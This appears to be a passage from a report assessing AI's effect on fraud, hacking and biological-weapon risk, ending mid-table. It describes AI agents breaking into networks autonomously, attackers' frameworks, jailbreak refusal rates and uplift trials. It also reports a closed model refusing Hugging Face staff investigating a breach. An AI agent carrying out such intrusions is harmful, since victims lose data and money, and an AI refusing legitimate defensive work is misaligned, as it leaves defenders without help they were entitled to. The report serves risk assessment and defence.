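The timing suggests that AI is not the main cause of the rise in fraud losses. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Losses then grew more slowly, nearly doubling over the next three years.

The size of the losses behind the increase also points to causes other than AI. The FTC told Congress in March 2026 that the increase came largely from more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Daily Hodl (2026). If AI had mainly widened the pool of victims, as Herley's argument predicts, much of the growth should have come from smaller losses. Very large losses fit better with long investment scams, which compounds were already running with human labour. Gressel and colleagues report that over four years criminals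 laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams, and that police catch fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators.

Payment systems matter because a scammer who persuades someone still has to move the money. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that victims lost more through bank payments than through any other payment method.

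Comparing countries helps separate these causes, since scammers can use the same AI against Americans and Britons. British losses to bank-transfer scams, in which the victim makes the payment, peaked at £583.2 million in 2021 and were £576.4 million in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. American losses more than doubled over roughly the same period. The comparison is rough, because British banks count confirmed cases of particular kinds and the FTC counts whatever consumers report. But if AI alone explained the American increase, British losses should also have risen well above their 2021 level.

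AI has probably raised fraud losses somewhat, mostly by helping organised gangs work faster and in more languages. Cryptocurrency, fast payments and the growth of scam compounds probably explain more of the rise so far. That could change if AI becomes cheaper than trafficked labour.

### Which defences work

Filters that look for suspicious text have mixed results. Heiding and colleagues found that one AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent, which would make it useless for most inboxes. Czybik and colleagues report that their university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 test emails. Gressel and colleagues tried three filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters caught none, because each message looks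 like ordinary friendliness.

Checking who is calling works better than judging how the caller sounds. Hanging up and calling a known number protects against a perfect voice clone as well as a bad one. It takes a minute, but people have to remember to do it while they are frightened or flattered.

Banks stop some scams after the victim has already been fooled. A retired doctor of 85 who clicked a link in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. According to TechRound, British banks' security checks stopped £1.45 billion of theft in 2024, or 67 pence of every pound criminals tried to steal. That rate is only correct if it excludes payments customers made themselves, which are the hardest for banks to stop. In 2025, British losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by 5 per cent, while losses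 from bank-transfer scams, in which customers are tricked into paying, rose by 19 per cent. AI may have contributed by making persuasion easier, but criminals also had good reason to turn to persuasion as technical theft became harder.

Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams. *UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the losses the rule covers. Across all bank-transfer scams the share was 61 per cent. Critics object that reimbursement does nothing to reduce what criminals take, but it gives banks a reason to block suspicious payments. It also keeps a scam from ruining the victim, which matters for the fourth step of the argument, that harm outruns repair.

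American efforts are more scattered. GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026) found at least 13 federal agencies working against scams, largely independently of one another. The FTC has obtained over $70 million for victims under a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government, about 2 per cent of what impostors took in 2025 alone. The FBI's Operation Level Up warns people who are in the middle of an investment scam, which can save money that no court would recover.

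Some measures of fraud have fallen while AI was spreading. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that the number of British bank-transfer scams fell by 20 per cent in 2024, which UK Finance credited to better detection and more aware customers. In Australia, where the government had set up a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023, reported losses fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion. Defenders can therefore reduce fraud, but the British rebound in 2025 suggests that they have to sustain their efforts.

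### When would fraud damage ordinary trust?

Fraud starts to threaten order when honest people stop dealing with strangers. Nobody has established how much fraud that would take, and the amount depends on how much people gain from each transaction. Suppose a shop makes $5 on a $100 order and loses the $95 it paid for the goods if the order is fraudulent. If one order in 20 is fraudulent, the loss cancels the profit on the other 19. If the rate is any higher, the shop will demand proof of identity or stop selling online.

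Overall fraud losses are far below a level that has caused a society to break down. Even the FTC's estimate of $196 billion is about 0.7 per cent of American GDP, whereas Albania's pyramid schemes owed savers about half of the country's GDP before they collapsed in 1997.

People could lose trust in security alerts much sooner than in other means of communication. The FTC notes that some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. If most such alerts are fake, sensible customers will ignore even the real ones. Labels that show where a recording came from may not fully solve this problem. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites findings from the US standards agency that people distrust authentic content more when its label is incomplete or marked as false than when it has no label.

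Official fraud figures count stolen money, but not the genuine calls people ignore or the purchases they abandon because they fear a scam. The British Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) comes closer to measuring this loss of trust because it asks how people approach payments and what they think about bank-transfer fraud, but it covers only that kind of fraud, in one country. A regular survey would measure the loss more directly if it asked people whether fear of a scam had made them refuse a genuine call or payment.

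## Has AI tipped hacking towards the attacker?

Hackers mostly exploit faults in computer systems. Owners and software makers can fix these faults, unlike the trust that fraudsters exploit, so AI's effect on hacking depends largely on how quickly they do it. By late 2026 AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, and break-ins using it had become noticeably more common, but nobody has yet shown a matching rise in the damage from hacking. Organisations that already handled basic security well have probably lost little, while those that leave old weaknesses unfixed are in more danger than before.

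### The race between exploit and patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an exploit can take advantage of. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so they race to build an exploit before users install the patch.

Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to build a working exploit after a patch came out, and AI cuts this to one day. The effect depends on how long each organisation takes to install the patch.

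| Organisation | Days to install the patch | Days exposed if an exploit takes 20 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with automatic updates | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large company that tests patches first | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospital that waits for a monthly maintenance slot | 30 | 10 | 29 |

Faster attackers make no difference to the small firm. The large company, which used to be safe, is now exposed for four days after each patch. The hospital is exposed for nearly three times as long as before.

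Some break-ins fall outside this race. In a zero-day attack, the attackers know about a flaw before any patch exists. Many other break-ins need no software flaw, because the attacker has a stolen password or finds a system that its owner left open to the internet. A software maker can't fix those mistakes for its customers. But an AI agent, a model that can use other software and act over many steps, still needs some weakness to start from. The head of Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

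### What the best models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI also found that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

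AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier tests, but Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find its own.

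On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI reported that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this before in its simulated networks.

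Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that limit what the test shows about real companies. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.

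The setup mistake matters less than the absence of a security team. Because of the mistake, the test mainly measured what a model can do once it has a foothold, and real attackers often get one by other means, such as phishing. A model that works for 15 hours on a closely watched network gives people many chances to notice it and cut it off, and the test can't measure how often they would. The simulation is closer to reality for a network that nobody watches at night.

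Other tests show fast progress, but with clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

The consultancy Booz Allen found a larger gap between tests and reality. Nearly every model it tested could exploit a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's report also says Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with a score of zero. In the later Zero Energy test,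 the models succeeded without a planted route, so the gap has probably narrowed.

AISI also measures the longest hacking task models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long the task would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The shorter doubling time means the length grows almost sixfold a year, rather than nearly threefold.

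OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level of risk. A model reaches this level if it can build zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had earlier rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

Safeguards keep much of this ability from ordinary users. In OpenAI's tests, where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those that look risky, so somebody who tried ten times in a row could lose access. One useful answer also wouldn't be enough for a complete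 attack, which takes a great many requests.

### What attackers have done

Real attackers mostly use less capable models, which they connect to a framework, a program that lets the model run ordinary hacking tools, read the results and choose what to try next. Most of these frameworks are designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Many are free to download.

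Until the autumn of 2026, there were more warnings about AI-assisted hacking than evidence of it. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to the wide availability of free frameworks and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, so both open and closed models contribute to the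 rise.

In November, Switzerland confirmed its first cyberattacks involving AI agents. The Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice of 24 November, stated that attackers had got into the victims' systems in every case the agency knew of. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes suppliers of electricity, water and telecommunications, and two of those three succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that no major disruption followed and that the victims also included small and medium-sized companies.

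Four successes in five attempts is probably far above the usual rate, because companies are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Researchers could also see the failures in another campaign, which began on 25 September. Over a few weeks, one hacker's agents tried to enter more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies, or 8 per cent, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker combined DeepSeek's models with Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), the models cost about $5,000, or $50 for each company breached.

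An 8 per cent success rate would be poor for a human expert who spends days on each target, but at about $4 per attempt it is very profitable. The agents still failed to break into most of the websites.

Microsoft described a faster intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the intruder was searching subscriber records that contained names, addresses and telephone numbers. The intruder also took over three more servers within 13 minutes and quickly tried alternatives whenever something failed. Microsoft traced the operation to a copy of CyberStrikeAI, a penetration-testing framework, but could not tell how much of the work the AI did rather than a person, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

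The company that owns CyberStrikeAI discontinued the framework in late November because criminals were abusing it. By then the intruder was running a modified version of another framework, ARTEX. Withdrawing a free tool, like withdrawing open model weights, does little to stop people who have a copy or a substitute.

In its November findings, Google reported that attackers were automating the search for flaws and their exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". It had found an attacker's server open to view, with software that compared popular web programs before and after each patch, worked out what the flaw had been, wrote an exploit and launched it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. When software can turn a patch into an attack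 without a person, anyone who takes weeks to install the patch is much more exposed.

Most of these attacks relied on known flaws. One exception began on 8 September, when agents attacked universities in East Asia. The operator, whom Amazon's investigators link to China, had given them a list of addresses and a one-line goal. At one university the agents failed to get in for nearly a day, despite trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. Zorz (2026) adds in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the operator stepped in for only one session, to direct the agents into a second university's network. The agents' persistence may have mattered as much as their ingenuity, since a human attacker might well have given up earlier.

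Governments are targets too. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. In October, attackers reportedly used ARTEX in an incident at the European Commission.

### Why counts of attacks mislead

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did. Five date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Adjusted for the incomplete year, the 2026 rate is about two and a half times the 2025 rate.

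The number of attacks may have grown more slowly or more quickly than that, because the database counts published reports, which, as its compilers point out, depend on what people notice and write up. Suppose attackers used AI 1,000 times in each of two years, and investigators published 8 per cent of the cases in the first year and 20 per cent in the second. The count would rise from 80 to 200 even though the number of attacks stayed the same. Security companies have good reason to look harder for AI use than they did in 2024, because customers and journalists are interested in it.

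Counting operations also hides their size. The campaign that breached about 100 companies would count as one entry, as does an unsuccessful phone call in which someone imitated a chief executive's voice. Many of the early entries, including the theft from Arup in Hong Kong, are deepfake frauds that have little to do with breaking into computers.

The evidence also varies in quality. The compilers grade 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

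The change in the AI's role may be more informative than the total number of cases. In every listed case from 2024, the AI only assisted a person. It ran at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 (16 per cent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45 per cent). An increase in reporting would not by itself produce this shift, but some of it may have come from investigators becoming keener to publish the cases where AI did most, because those make better stories.

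Future counts could also understate the number of attacks. Google and the NCSC both find that today's agents leave a lot of traces and are fairly easy to detect. If attackers make the agents stealthier, reports could fall while attacks increase.

### Faster experts or capable beginners?

AI can increase hacking by helping skilled groups do more of it, or by enabling people who could not hack before. A skilled group that works faster will mostly do more of what it already does, such as stealing data to sell. Beginners would have other motives, including grudges and curiosity, and police would not already know them from earlier crimes.

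Most of the evidence is about speed. The NCSC found no new weaknesses being exploited in the attacks it studied, and judged that the tools the agents run "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already has. It says the agent frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not their goals.

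Speed alone can do a great deal of harm, even if the attacker becomes no more skilled. Suppose a criminal working by hand can try 20 websites a month and gets into 8 per cent of them, which is one or two. With AI agents that try 1,200 a month at the same success rate, the criminal would get into about 100, or 60 times as many.

There is less evidence that AI has turned beginners into capable hackers. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes a confirmed case from March 2025 of a novice who built malicious software with AI. It also lists two cases from early 2025 in which teenagers may have used AI-made programs against a Japanese internet café chain and a mobile phone company, but it grades the AI's role in both as only suspected. Beginners are probably underrepresented in such lists because investigators often never identify the attacker, as in the Swiss cases.

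The attack on the universities suggests how this could change. The operator probably had some skill, because somebody had to install the framework and later chose to extend the attack to a second network. But giving the agents their instructions took almost no skill, and the agents found a flaw that no one had reported. A beginner with the same software and model might have got equally far at the first university. The operator also made a beginner's mistake by leaving the framework's controls open to anyone on the internet, which is how Amazon saw what the agents were doing.

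### What defenders have gained

Defenders have used AI to find software flaws on a scale that was impossible before. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Recorded flaws are ones that somebody has found and disclosed, often with a patch, so a high total partly reflects defenders' success.

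VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, but the total number of flaws is much larger. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. In Google's data, too, exploits rose with disclosures, and both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, against an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is too little to establish a trend, but a rise would matter because prompt patching doesn't protect against zero-days.

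The share may still rise, because attackers can take months to exploit a flaw. Defenders also waste time on false alarms. Google describes a flood of AI-written exploits that don't work, despite claims that they do.

Large software makers seem able to keep up with the discoveries. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft normally combines many fixes in one update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches. However, they must trust that such a large update won't break anything, and organisations that test updates first may need longer to do so.

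Smaller projects are further behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In a critical review of the ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 per cent of these flaws are therefore marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger recording it, and others may have received the reports only recently. But volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software in their spare time, and AI can send them reports much faster than they can check them. An attacker with a similar model could find some of the same flaws before they are fixed.

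AI can also help an organisation check its own systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform. The models found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Attackers' agents look for neglected weaknesses like this. However, AISI had engineering, security and hacking specialists to run the search and fix the problems, and a small clinic doesn't have such staff.

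Overly broad safeguards on closed models can also block defenders, who may then turn to open-weight models. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models for download. When its staff asked a closed American model to help investigate, the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which did help. Axios reports that the breach involved OpenAI's models, so it is weak evidence of what criminals can do.

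Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse its requests, and open weights are only one way to provide that. OpenAI, for instance, runs a programme called Daybreak that gives approved security professionals a version of its model with fewer refusals. That works for organisations that have applied beforehand, but a town council that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait for approval. It could use an open-weight model at once if someone there knew how.

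Even with equally good models, defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, makes this argument in *One does not simply defend agentically*, and expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. An attacker whose agent mistakenly crashes a victim's server loses one target among hundreds, but a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly shuts down the server that holds patient records suffers the kind of outage an attack could cause. Defenders therefore keep people in charge of such decisions, which slows them down. Chismon thinks automatic defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on, so this disadvantage could shrink as it improves.

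### Has the damage grown?

The documented AI attacks have so far been ordinary crimes, serious for the victims but modest in their overall harm. Intruders copied subscriber records, planted software for later use and took some websites offline. In October an attacker's agent got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of the users of OpenCode, a programming tool, and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

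Broader measures of damage through 2024 don't show an effect of AI either. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that in 2023 victims paid about $1.25 billion to ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's data and demand money to restore it. In 2024, as chatbots spread, payments fell to about $814 million, partly because police disrupted two large gangs and more victims refused to pay. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they show only that the first years of widely available AI did not cause a surge in payments.

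As far as anyone knows, AI also played little part in the most expensive attacks on record. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, mostly because factories and their suppliers stood idle for weeks. No published estimate for an attack by AI agents is close to that amount.

Two things could plausibly explain why attacks are rising but damage is modest. One is delay. Intruders often spend weeks inside a network before they demand a ransom, and full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet, so the cost of the autumn's break-ins may not have appeared. The other is that breaking in is only one of the difficult parts of an attack. A gang still has to find something valuable, put pressure on the victim and launder the payment. AI speeds up some of this work, but a victim with good backups can still restore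 its data and refuse to pay. If delay is the reason, ransom payments and outages should rise clearly during 2027, while the second explanation gives no reason to expect such a rise.

### Who has lost ground

The balance has moved towards attackers for organisations with old, unpatched weaknesses that anyone on the internet can reach. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and its Swiss counterpart recommends familiar precautions: put fewer systems on the internet, require a second proof of identity as well as a password, and install critical patches within 24 hours. An organisation that does all this should withstand most current attacks. Before AI agents were common, an organisation that didn't take these precautions might have gone unnoticed for years, because human attackers didn't have time to look for it.

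Size alone doesn't protect a company, as Deere and Cummins found. A large company has thousands of systems, and an attacker may get in through one it forgot to secure. But it can usually afford to hire staff to watch its network, bring in specialists to remove an intruder and survive a few weeks of disruption. Large software and cloud companies are in the strongest position, because they can use the best AI models to find flaws in their own code and fix them for all their customers at once.

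Hospitals, water companies and local governments are worse placed. Their defences are slow to change because they depend on old equipment, have to operate continuously and have little time to test anything new, according to *SoK*, a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). The advice to install patches within 24 hours is therefore hardest to follow where a failure would hurt the public most. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency because of a ransomware attack.

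Money is part of the problem. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. A supplier that installs patches for its customers can protect their email and records, but it can do less for a hospital scanner or a water pump, which the owner may have to replace.

Open-weight models have taken four to eight months to match some earlier closed models. If they take as long to match GPT-6.2 Astra, attackers will get its abilities without its safeguards sometime between March and July 2027. Few hospitals could replace their old equipment by then, but most could take it off the internet.

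## Could AI enable a small group to make a biological weapon?

A contagious disease spreads from its first victims without further work by the attacker, whereas a hacker has to break into each company separately. Arguments that wide access to AI could end in catastrophe therefore rely mostly on engineered epidemics. AI now answers hard questions about virology better than most virologists, and it has probably made parts of building a biological weapon easier. Nobody has shown that it can guide beginners through the whole process, but the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

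### Why one success could be enough

If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The number of deaths therefore depends much more on the disease and on how people respond than on how much of the pathogen the attackers made.

Natural pandemics give some idea of how many people a biological attack could kill. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones. The 1918 pandemic may have killed 50 million people, between 2 and 3 per cent of the world's population. That is far below the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation, so an attack would have to cause a pandemic much worse than any of the past century to reach it. An epidemic as bad as Covid-19 would still kill far more people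 than any terrorist attack in history.

Contagion also deters most attackers, because a group with a homeland or followers to protect can't confine an epidemic to its enemies. The exceptions are the very few people who don't care who dies, and people who misjudge what they are doing.

### Where attackers have failed

A biological attack has five broad stages. Someone has to want to cause mass death, plan a feasible attack, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen so that it infects people.

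Help from AI matters most at the stages where attackers usually fail. Suppose that a group with the intent has a one-in-five chance of getting through each of the other four stages, so that its overall chance of success is 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴). If AI raised its chance of planning well from 20 to 80 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise fourfold, to 0.64 per cent. Even perfect planning would raise it only fivefold, to 0.8 per cent. If AI raised the chance of planning well to 80 per cent and also doubled the group's chance of succeeding in the laboratory, the overall chance would be 1.28 per cent, eight times the original.

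The best-documented failed attempt to make a biological weapon was by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement behind the 1995 nerve gas attack. It had more than 10,000 members, hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. It obtained equipment without much trouble but failed both in the laboratory and in releasing the agents.

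Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of the group's weapons programmes. They stressed that the work depended heavily on practical experience that the members lacked. They also compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed. An AI adviser that could explain why an experiment had failed would have helped Aum where it was weakest, and Aum could have consulted it without recruiting an outsider who might talk to the police.

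People who already have the skill are a different problem. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. The anthrax did not spread from person to person, which kept the number of deaths low.

The users who worried Anthropic in September 2026 were also scientists. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the Claude chatbot for research that could have contributed to weapons, until Anthropic blocked them. Such research often has peaceful uses, so the cases don't prove that anyone meant harm. Anthropic could intervene only because Claude is a closed model.

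### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot failed experiments, which specialists normally learn from experience. Experts answer about 22 per cent of the questions correctly, even in their own fields. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

Newer models have beaten that result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered epidemics, saw no sudden jump in ability. The newer model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test but did worse on two other biology tests. It was tested with its outer filters switched off, and the score excludes questions it refused to answer, so ordinary users get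 less help than the score suggests.

AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices several sets of written questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models did alone, so they didn't get the full benefit of what the models could do.

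None of these tests requires anyone to handle equipment. A person in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice, and a model that gives the correct answer can help with only part of that.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little lab experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, using a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that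 together resemble the work of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could not measure AI's effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the main result,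 so it deserves less weight. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find. But participants had only eight weeks and no teacher, while a determined group could take a year, divide the work and recruit someone with training.

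The result could mean that beginners lacked practical skill or that the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out. One step was choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent.

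Bad advice therefore explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes they identified, and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to think the trial understates how much AI can help beginners now, but it doesn't show by how much. Someone who avoids one mistake may fail at the next step, and more than half of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still didn't finish the task. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still anticipating a trial with stronger models.

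### What the ratings mean

OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It first applied the rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, gives GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating. The level above, "Critical", includes models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat.

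In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that it belongs in the Critical category but isn't confident. Two models rated High can differ a great deal, so the risk may have changed even though the rating hasn't since 2025.

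Governments have mostly reported on particular AI abilities instead of giving an overall rating. Britain's AISI found in 2025 that leading models had become better than experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. Such findings measure the models' own performance, so they don't show how much a person could achieve with one.

OpenAI has also tried to measure the worst that people could do with one of its own open-weight models. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology, as an attacker with money and expertise might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even this version did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The retrained model did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biological tests, but not by enough to advance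 what was already available for download. The release therefore seemed to add little risk.

That was a sound way to test a release, and few other developers have published anything like it. But the reassuring result applies only to one model in the summer of 2025. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on biological tasks, which implies that open-weight models are now well ahead of o3.

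### How much forecasters think AI adds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology for its July 2025 paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Another 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers. The table gives the experts' median estimate for 2028 and the chance over ten years if the annual chance stayed the same.

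| Situation | Chance in a year | Chance over ten years |
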